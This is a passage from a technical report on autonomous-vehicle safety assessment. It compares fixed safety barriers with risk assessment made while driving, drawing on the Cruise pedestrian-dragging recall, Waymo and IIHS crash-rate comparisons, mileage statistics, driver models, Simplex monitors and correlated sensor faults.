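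In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore selected the pull-over. Cruise said this could happen, for example, when a pedestrian was lying low on the ground in the car's path. As in the Waymo cases, the software had failed to identify which rule applied. But here the selected rule made the mistake dangerous, because it required the car to move even though the software had not determined what was underneath.

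The designers had a good reason for each branch of the routine, but the routine apparently lacked a check between branches, such as requiring the car to account for every person it had just been tracking before it moved. A bow-tie diagram that ended at the collision would not have revealed the need for one. The right-hand side of the diagram has to cover what the car does after the first impact and who could be hurt by it.

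Accident records would not have helped much beforehand. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so even at a rate of one per 10 million miles, there was only about a 40% chance that it had already had such a collision. Human crash records include cases of drivers dragging people, but an engineer designing a parking routine would have had to think to look for them.

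Cruise's early reports of this crash also left out its most important part, the dragging of the pedestrian, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for the omission. An engineer at another company who read only those reports would have learned that a pedestrian was thrown into the path of a taxi, which no driving system could easily have prevented, but would not have learned about the pull-over that followed.

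Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision of this kind. California had already suspended the company's permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator, according to an analysis published by the California State Assembly. Cruise later returned to the road with human drivers on board, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fix got little testing on the road.

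Staying still is probably the better default when a car cannot tell whom or what it has hit. But it is another fixed response, and it would sometimes be wrong. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and one that stops with a wheel on somebody's leg may have to. A remote worker could decide in such cases, but only with a camera that shows the ground beneath the car.

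## Judging the evidence for each approach

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each discovered weaknesses in their software after something went wrong on a public road. A developer writes a safety case to argue beforehand that the remaining weaknesses are acceptably rare or harmless, and an assessor decides whether the evidence supports that argument. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN regulation of June 2026 as built around a safety case and a safety management system (the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risk). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft relied more on these, and on monitoring cars in service, than on pass-or-fail tests, so much depends on how well assessors can judge evidence.

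### What each safety case has to show

A safety case for barriers rests on the claims that the list of hazards is complete enough and that each barrier works when needed. Suppose the list covers 95% of the serious accidents a car would otherwise have, and the barriers stop 99% of those. Just under 6% of the accidents would still happen. Making the barriers ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 5.1%, because nearly all the remaining accidents would come from unlisted hazards.

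Nobody can measure that 95% directly, but a developer can record how often its test cars meet a hazard that is not on the list. If new hazards still turn up every week, the list is not ready.

For dynamic risk assessment, the developer has to show that the car's picture of the scene, its predictions and its risk estimates are all accurate enough across the ODD. How accurate they need to be depends on what the car does with the estimate. In the earlier example of the parked van, the car slowed from 50 to 40 km/h once the chance of a pedestrian stepping out passed about 1 in 26,000. If it estimates 1 in 100,000 when the true chance is 1 in 50,000, it drives at 50 km/h either way. If it estimates 1 in 30,000 when the true chance is 1 in 20,000, the error is proportionally smaller, but the car drives too fast. An assessor should therefore check how often errors change the car's action, with separate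 results for rain, darkness and school streets.

Three standards cover different parts of these arguments:

- **ISO 26262** deals with faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a brake controller that stops responding. It helps to show that the computer enforcing a barrier, or calculating a risk, does so reliably. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises it for looking at these parts and not at the vehicle as a system.
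- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough. Uber's software in Tempe is an example, because it ran as written and still failed to predict Herzberg's path. This standard covers most of the argument about perception and prediction, and also the search for hazards missing from a barrier designer's list.
- **UL 4600** deals with the safety case itself. It sets out what the developer has to address and support with evidence, but leaves the design of the car to the developer.

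None of them specifies how accurate a risk estimate or how complete a list of hazards must be, so the developer has to choose a figure and defend it.

### Fleet crash rates

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash statistics for driverless cars. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

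| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rates correspond to about 182 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Accounting only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so its interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%.

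These intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark, which are harder to quantify. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

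An independent study makes it possible to check how much that weighting matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They calculated human injury-crash rates for whole urban areas, without weighting by neighbourhood or correcting for unreported crashes. Removing the reporting correction from Waymo's figures puts the two benchmarks on a similar footing:

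| City | Waymo's benchmark, correction removed | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The benchmarks are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco, probably because its cars work mainly in the dense city while the IIHS figure includes quieter places around it. The two also cover different years. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a taxi in a crowded centre should not be judged by conditions in the suburbs. But with the IIHS benchmark and the same reporting correction, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64%.

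Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison, with a different way of handling unreported crashes. They read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

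The judgements were subjective, and the narratives often lacked detail. In seven of the 64 crashes, nobody knew whether anyone had been hurt. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72% lower than the human rate. The overall crash rate also varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

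This study addresses part of an earlier dispute. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) accepted that there are good reasons to expect driverless cars to be safer, but doubted that anyone had proved it. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of Waymo's figures agreed that they would be more credible from somebody else, but said that nobody else had taken on the work. The IIHS researchers have now done so, although they relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for the same comparison. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

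Another objection is that a driverless car often carries nobody who could be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did. That is a good answer, but the injury figure is still affected by the empty cars.

Weather is a more serious limit. Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, points out in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that most of the data come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. The 82% figure therefore provides little evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

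### Why the crash rate cannot credit either approach

Waymo's figures are good evidence that its whole service causes fewer injuries than human driving on the streets where it operates. The service includes sensors, maps, fixed limits, risk estimates made while driving, remote workers and decisions about where to send the cars. Waymo does not publish how its software combines the fixed limits with the risk estimates, and it has not reported crash rates with either one switched off.

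Breaking the crashes down by type still does not show which mechanism reduced them. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. A fixed rule to stop at red lights could explain much of the difference, but so could accurate predictions of crossing traffic, or a driver that never drinks or looks at a phone. Crediting one mechanism would require a test in which only that mechanism changes.

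A low crash rate can also hide a faulty barrier. The Austin school-bus violations caused no known collisions, so they added nothing to Waymo's injury count. The total also combines many versions of the software, so a new fault would take time to show up among 271 million miles of older driving. Waymo uses these statistics to check a release afterwards, not to decide whether it is safe enough. It makes that decision beforehand, in its safety case.

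### How many miles are enough

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives a simple rule. After *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

3 / *n*

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, which puts the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would still have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes, so this result is very weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

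A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 215 million with one, to bring the upper limit on its fatal crash rate down to the human rate. These distances would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. In The New Republic, Koopman puts the distance needed to judge fatalities at a billion miles. The arithmetic supports roughly that figure. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes in that distance, and a fleet half as dangerous would have about 11. The 95% interval around 11 runs from 5.5 to 19.7, which only just excludes 22.

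A growing fleet can cover such distances quickly. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average US driver. Its cars now drive millions of miles a week, but their software also changes. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a major update every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate is about 9 per 100 million miles, over four times the human rate. An assessor can count miles from older versions only after deciding that the update changed nothing important.

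The same rule works for a single barrier if *n* is the number of times the car needed it. After 300 stopped school buses without a violation, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 such buses a year could pass 100 of them illegally. The count has to include buses that the cars failed to recognise, so the developer needs an independent record, such as footage from the buses' own cameras.

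### Allowing for different road conditions

The 3/*n* rule counts every mile equally, so a million miles on dry suburban roads give the same limit as a million in heavy city rain, although the rainy miles are much better evidence. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes a method that keeps road conditions separate. The method is *Bayesian*: it starts with an estimate and its uncertainty, then updates both as evidence arrives.

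For each condition, the method estimates the chance of an accident per mile and the share of driving that takes place there. It multiplies the two and adds up the results. Popov's 2026 talk includes an invented example with five conditions and five cars, each of which drives 100 miles. The starting estimates, and the miles of one of the cars, are:

| Condition | Share of driving | Accidents per 1,000 miles | Miles this car drove |
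|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 45 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 9 |

The average starts at 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles and rises to 3.0 after the car completes its 100 miles without an accident. Each condition now looks slightly safer, but the car evidently spends far more time in the most dangerous one than the starting estimates assumed. A method that recorded only "100 miles, no accidents" would have missed this and lowered the estimate.

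Popov also suggests that cars share their records, so that each car can use its own trips to estimate where it drives and the whole fleet's miles to estimate how dangerous each condition is. In the example, the fleet drove 500 miles without an accident, which lowers this car's estimate from 3.0 to 2.6. Another car of the same design, driven mostly in the third and fourth conditions, has an estimate of 1.9. A manufacturer could therefore warn or recall only the cars whose surroundings make them too risky.

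Popov contrasts this with *conservative Bayesian inference*, which uses the starting estimate that leads to the most cautious conclusion. In the example, that method gave a slightly more optimistic result than Popov's when there were no accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, its result was so pessimistic that Popov considers the method of little practical use.

The benefits of Popov's own method have been shown only on invented cases, because the crash databases Popov checked in the US, Britain and Germany lacked the detail needed to test it. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides up the conditions, since dangerous streets may not show up in an average. Despite the word "dynamic" in its name, the method estimates how safe a car is in its current pattern of use and does not choose between braking and swerving.

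### Comparing the car with a model driver

Crash rates compare an ADS with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Regulators often want a stricter comparison. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver, both of which can brake but not steer. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate crashes the ADS should avoid from unpreventable ones.

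One model uses fixed thresholds. When another car starts to cut in, the model does nothing until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, to represent perception and reaction, and brakes hard if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

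Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers recreated the events on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

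| | Fixed-threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Typical (median) difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

The three crashes involved cars that cut in quickly because the delay before the model can brake is fixed, so a faster car gets further across in that time. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide leaves a lane 3.6 metres wide. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it has only just crossed the line when the model is ready to brake, but at 1.5 m/s it is already 1.2 metres into the next lane.

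The fuzzy model can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite earlier tests in ordinary motorway traffic, where it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. They conclude that the first model is not competent enough and the fuzzy model is too careful. An ADS that only matches the first model could crash where an ordinary attentive driver would not. Requiring it to match the fuzzy model might mean expecting it to avoid crashes that no reasonable driver could avoid.

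The choice of events makes the human drivers look better than they are. Every event was a near-crash, so the selection guaranteed a human success rate of 100%. The fatal crashes in Chandler had the reverse problem. The researchers also left out drivers who were distracted or steered away. The crash count is small, at three in 24, and the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from about 3% to 32%. The difference in timing is firmer evidence than the crash count.

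The newer UN regulation also requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but it gives manufacturers more freedom in how they apply that standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment under which manufacturers explain their approach, and no approach is presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the requirement with very different driver models, so an assessor would have to examine the model as closely as the car.

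### Waymo's attentive driver and the Santa Monica collision

The attentive driver in Waymo's Chandler simulations is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly events contradict what the driver expected, not on a fixed delay like the one that caused problems in the UN model. Waymo does not use NIEON for crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

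Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts the attentive driver as a test with the one Koopman prefers, a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the context. The difference matters most before a conflict begins. An attentive driver can brake promptly when a child appears, while a careful one may already have slowed down because there is a school nearby.

Waymo used its model publicly after the collision with a child in Santa Monica. The company said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the difference in impact speed comes entirely from the human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later. It is plausible that a person would respond that much later than a computer, but a small change in the assumed response time would change the result considerably.

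The comparison also starts the human driver at 17 mph. At 10 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs only 1.4 metres to stop once the brakes act, and it covers less ground while the driver reacts. An attentive person who had slowed to that speed would probably have stopped in time. Waymo's figure is therefore evidence that its car reacted quickly, which benefited the child, but not that 17 mph was the right speed near a school at drop-off time.

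Teoh and colleagues report that the NTSB has also opened an investigation and that the child was nine. The investigation would help most in judging the two approaches if it found out why the car was going 17 mph. The car might have followed a fixed limit for the street, or estimated the chance of a hidden child and set its speed accordingly. Comparing the car with a model driver that starts at the same speed cannot show which explanation is right.

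### Testing both approaches on the same scenes

Two of the studies above compare a fixed trigger with a graded measure of danger on the same events. The iPrism researchers compared their risk-based controller with braking at a fixed time to collision, and Olleja and colleagues compared the two UN models. In both studies, the graded method avoided more collisions overall. But neither shows which approach is safer, because a single braking threshold is a much weaker baseline than a full set of barriers from a hazard analysis, and the UN models are standards for judging cars, not systems for driving them.

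A fair comparison would use one car, with the same sensors and the same scenes, and run it with barriers only, with risk assessment only and with both. It would have to include ordinary traffic as well as conflicts, so that a system could not win by braking constantly. Without such a test, an assessor has to match each kind of evidence to the claims it can support:

| Evidence | Fixed barriers | Risk assessment while driving |
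|---|---|---|
| Fleet crash rates | Support the whole car, not any one barrier | Support the whole car, not its risk estimates |
| Records of each time a limit applied | Strong, if they include cases the car failed to recognise | Useful only where a risk estimate triggers the limit |
| Predictions checked against what happened | Useful for barriers that rely on predictions | Strong for common events, weak for rare ones |
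| Replays of old crashes, as in Chandler | Good for known human errors, weak for new hazards | Test the response, but not whether the probabilities are right |
| Comparison with a model driver | Tests last-moment braking | Tests reactions, but often not the choice of speed beforehand |
| Recalls and investigations | Reveal missing or unrecognised limits, but not how often limits work | Reveal bad judgements, but not how often judgement helps |
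| Laboratory tests of single systems | Can isolate one barrier, in chosen conditions | Can isolate one risk measure, in chosen conditions |

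## Choosing between the approaches and combining them

It makes more sense for a designer to decide which approach to rely on mainly for each hazard than to pick one for the whole car. A stopped school bus, for example, calls for different treatment from a plastic bag on a motorway.

### Four questions about each hazard

If accident records, traffic law or a hazard analysis show how a hazard leads to harm, engineers can choose where to interrupt the sequence of events. Otherwise, the car has to assess the risk as it drives.

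The choice depends partly on whether the car can reliably recognise the situation. As Waymo's closed-lane incidents showed, a rule has no effect if the car doesn't notice that it applies, though a limit based on time or place can sometimes replace it. Risk assessment also depends on recognition, but it can respond in proportion to a 30% chance that the situation is present, while a rule usually requires a yes-or-no decision.

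The choice between the approaches depends partly on whether one fixed response is always safe. Staying still behind a school bus is almost always safe, but pulling over after a collision is not always safe, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

*How costly are false alarms?* Suppose a needless response does harm *C*, and failing to respond to a real hazard does harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the car should respond when

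*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 0.5 and waiting needlessly behind a bus has a harm of 0.0001, the car should wait even if the chance that the bus is letting children off is only 0.02%. If hard braking on a motorway has an expected harm of 0.01 and the collision it prevents has a harm of 0.3, the car should brake hard only if the chance of that collision is above about 3%.

A fixed rule is a good way to handle stopped school buses because the law already prescribes the response and a false alarm causes only a short wait. Recognizing the bus is the weakest part, as Waymo's repeated violations show, so the rule needs a backup, such as extra limits on certain streets during school hours.

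Cut-ins on a motorway are just as well documented, but no single response suits them all. Easing off the accelerator is often enough, and a car that braked hard whenever a neighbouring car drifted towards the line could cause a rear-end collision. Risk assessment should choose the response in most cases, with emergency braking as a backup. In the iPrism simulations, the risk-based controller handled cut-ins far better than braking at a fixed time to collision.

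Standing water is harder to classify because a car can often detect the surface but not the depth. Stopping is usually right on a quiet street but can cause a rear-end collision on a fast road. A designer can combine the approaches by setting a fixed limit that keeps the car off roads with a flood warning. On other roads, the car estimates the depth from clues, such as lane markings that show through the water, and stops early and gently if it finds no such clues.

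Barriers learned from past accidents interrupt known sequences of events, and an object that no engineer anticipated has no such sequence. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes two ways to treat situations that a risk model labels neither safe nor dangerous. A permissive designer treats them as safe until analysis reveals a danger, while a restrictive one treats them as dangerous until analysis shows otherwise. Gleirscher uses the permissive approach because the restrictive one can begin by ruling out everything. For an unknown object in the lane, a mixture seems better. The car would never drive into anything its sensors measure as solid, but would use risk estimates to decide whether to brake or steer around it.

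| Hazard | Well documented? | Reliably recognised? | Fixed response always safe? | Cost of a false alarm | What should carry the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Yes | Usually | Almost always | Low | Fixed rule |
| Cut-in on a motorway | Yes | The car is, but not the driver's intention | No | High | Risk assessment, with emergency braking underneath |
| Standing water | Yes | The surface is, but not the depth | No | Medium | Fixed limit for forecast floods, risk assessment elsewhere |
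| Object never seen before | No | Often as an obstacle, but not by type | No | High at speed | Risk assessment, with a general rule against hitting solid objects |

### Forbidding some actions and ranking the rest

In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, Müller, Jung and colleagues discussed 40 papers on vehicles, robots and medical systems and found that no single architecture had yet met all the relevant safety requirements. A common way to combine the approaches is to use barriers to remove forbidden actions and risk assessment to rank the rest. At the school bus, for example, the rule makes the car wait, and risk assessment is used only to choose how to approach and where to stop.

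Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division, describes a similar design. It treats clear traffic laws as "invariants" that every driver must obey. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a "Proposer-Ranker" architecture, in which the software first proposes a broad set of possible behaviours. This is the company's own account and does not show that the design reduces crashes.

*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) presents a framework intended to cover both of Wardziński's strategies. Engineers list the hazards in advance and give each one a set of phases, such as inactive, active and mitigated. The planner then looks for actions that lead to the safest reachable state. One state counts as safer than another only if it is better for at least one hazard and worse for none. If braking removes a danger ahead but creates one behind, this ordering cannot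 rank braking against driving on. The framework therefore also supports risk assessment by letting engineers attach probabilities and severities.

### A simple monitor over a complex planner

Another design, the *Simplex* architecture, lets a complex planner drive while a simpler program checks it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. A safety filter does a similar job by adjusting the planner's command instead of switching controllers. Simplex is attractive because engineers only have to prove the monitor and the safe controller correct, not the neural network. But they have to design a new switching rule for each system.

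Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a monitor that uses a laser scanner and simple geometry to detect obstacles. A formula gives the height an obstacle needs at each distance for the monitor to be certain of detecting it. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. In the CARLA simulator, the researchers made a learned driving program overlook a stationary object, either in the car's own lane or harmlessly in the next one. They ran each set-up ten times:

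| System | Runs with a collision, object in the car's lane | Runs finished, object in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the monitor | 0 | 1 |
| With the monitor and lane data | 0 | 7 |

The monitor prevented every collision, but in nine runs out of ten it also stopped the car for an object that was not in the way, because it could not determine which lane the object was in. When it was given the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries, it mostly eased off the accelerator for objects in the next lane instead of braking.

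Safety engineers normally don't let a monitor rely on the software it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can safely use a learned output if faults in that output are independent of the fault the monitor guards against. They argue that lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition. That is debatable in their test, because both outputs came from the same end-to-end model and sensor data. If both outputs are wrong together, the monitor could dismiss an object directly ahead as being in the next lane. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so the results don't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

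A monitor can also warn the planner before taking over. In a separate test with a planner that could accept these warnings, the car got past the overlooked object in 29 of 39 runs. In the CARLA runs with the object in the car's lane, the car always stopped and never finished the route.

Commercial developers describe similar arrangements. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, and an NVIDIA product brief mentions safety guardrails and a fallback plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists onboard validation of correctness and safety among the benefits of its design. These accounts show that companies have adopted the idea, but they don't show how well the monitors work.

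### Tracking the condition of each barrier

A barrier that works on a clear day may be much weaker in heavy rain or with a dirty camera. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed *ReSonAte* to track such changes while the car drives. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers draw a bow-tie diagram at design time. In the test car's diagram, the causes are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The loss of control is the moment when the car is approaching one of them too fast. The learned driving software is the barrier before that moment, and radar-based emergency braking is the barrier after it.
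2. The engineers simulate each cause separately and count how often the barrier works in each condition. They used 300 simulations to measure how well the driving software handled vehicles ahead.
3. On the road, monitors report the current condition. Six of them check three cameras for blur and blockage, and a seventh detects images unlike the training data. The estimate for emergency braking falls as rain gets heavier, and drops to zero if the radar fails.
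4. The software combines these figures into an expected number of collisions per minute.

For a condition that is simply present or absent, step 2 uses a formula that allows for small samples. If a barrier failed in *k* of *n* simulations, its estimated chance of success is

1 − (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Nine failures in 48 simulations with a blurred camera give a success rate of 80%. A barrier that never failed in eight simulations gets a success rate of 90% rather than 100%.

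The calculation in step 4 multiplies the rate of each cause by the chance that every barrier on its path fails. Suppose the car meets two pedestrians or vehicles a minute, the driving software handles 95% of them, and emergency braking handles 90% of the rest. The collision rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 per minute. If a blurred camera cuts the software's success rate to 70% and rain cuts the emergency braking's to 60%, the collision rate rises to 2 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.24 per minute, which means a 21% chance of a collision within a minute. The car could stop once the rate passes a set limit. The estimate describes the car's overall condition, so the planner cannot use it to choose between braking and swerving.

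The researchers tested the method in CARLA on 46 scenes with varying weather, brightness and camera faults, which gave 608 results. They compared its changing estimates with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute. The fixed rate had an advantage because it was set in hindsight, from the average they had observed. The changing estimates still fitted the results better, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −709.8 against −740.7. They made each result about 5% more likely on average, a clear but modest improvement.

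The method tended to overestimate the danger when it predicted more than one collision a minute. A more serious limit is that the simulated car crashed almost once a minute. Such frequent crashes make data quick to collect, but they cannot show whether the estimates would be accurate for a car that crashes once in a million miles.

The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on lengthened each driving cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on the researchers' desktop computer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.3 metres in the shorter time and 3 metres in the longer one. Faster chips would reduce the delay, but a designer should allow time for the monitors as well as the calculation.

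### Revising the risk after deployment

Barriers can also weaken over months, as operators relax them to save time and nothing bad happens. Aviation safety specialists call this *practical drift*. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose detecting it by updating the risk estimate with operating data and comparing the result with the level the regulator approved.

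Their invented example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. One barrier disconnects the network when it goes wrong. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, a success rate of 0.75. In service, the operator lets the network stay connected for longer, and the barrier then fails in four of ten taxi operations. Adding the two sets of results gives

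(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

The four failures also mean that the runway markings were hidden more often than expected. Together, the two changes raise the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the approved baseline. The risk stays in the same official category, so an operator who checked only the category would miss the increase. When the operator then relaxes emergency braking as well, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the baseline. This breaches the safety target, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

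If the barrier had instead worked in all ten operations, its estimated success rate would have risen to 0.81. An operator could use such evidence to argue for relaxing a limit that is stricter than necessary.

One weakness of the method is that it gives old tests as much weight as new data. The barrier worked in 60% of operations after the change, but the estimate fell only to 71%, because 32 tests of the original version outweighed ten uses of the relaxed one. A car maker would face the same problem after every major software update, and should give less weight to results from before the update. Denney and Pai set a separate alarm at more than two failures in ten operations, which would catch this case sooner. They intend the method for use between journeys, so it complements ReSonAte, which updates its estimate during the journey.

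### When both layers share a fault

ReSonAte multiplies the barriers' failure rates, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. A monitor has the same weakness if it depends on the planner's sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 10% of objects, together they miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same objects.

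Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a laser-only detector on the same public driving recordings, with 187,544 labelled objects. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share that both would miss if their errors were unrelated:

| Distance | Camera missed | Laser scanner missed | Both, if unrelated | Both, measured |
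|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At close range, the detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A safety case should therefore measure joint failures directly instead of multiplying the detectors' separate failure rates. The miss rates themselves don't apply to a production car, because the objects include partly hidden ones and a car has several chances to detect each object as it approaches.

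Some faults affect every sensor at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light, which overexposes cameras and saturates laser scanners, significantly increased safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults that arise before the software combines the sensor data, such as a frozen image or a calibration error that makes objects appear shifted sideways while each sensor still appears to work normally.

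The usual remedy is to give the monitor separate sensors that work on a different physical principle. In ReSonAte's test car, for example, the driving software used cameras and emergency braking used radar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* cautions that different principles reduce shared weaknesses but do not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends dedicated software to detect and diagnose sensor faults. Cao and colleagues mapped where each sensor tends to be reliable and added the map to four existing detection systems. The map raised their accuracy scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points out of 100, though the smallest gain, on the best system, could have been due to chance.

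In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), failures of the driving policy, including its monitors, affect safety more than failures of perception, because perception rarely fails on the same hazard as the policy. This result depends on the assumed failure rates. In one experiment, the policy's failure rate is 0.001 when perception fails and as low as 0.000001 when perception works. At those rates, perception failures cause half the accidents if they affect just one hazard in 1,000. The rate of 0.001 also seems optimistic for a car that has not detected the hazard properly.

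### When the rules leave no permitted action

Barriers can conflict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane. If the car may never leave its lane, it cannot get past. Engineers could write an exception, but Halder and colleagues note that listing every conflict in advance is often intractable. They also warn that methods based on control barrier functions may find no solution when the rules are complex.

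Their remedy is to rank the rules. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. In the example, it rejects a path that hits something, then chooses a path that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane over one that stays out of the lane. With strict ranking, a trivial gain on a high-ranking rule can outweigh a large loss on a lower one, so the planner could wait ten minutes to gain an extra centimetre of clearance.

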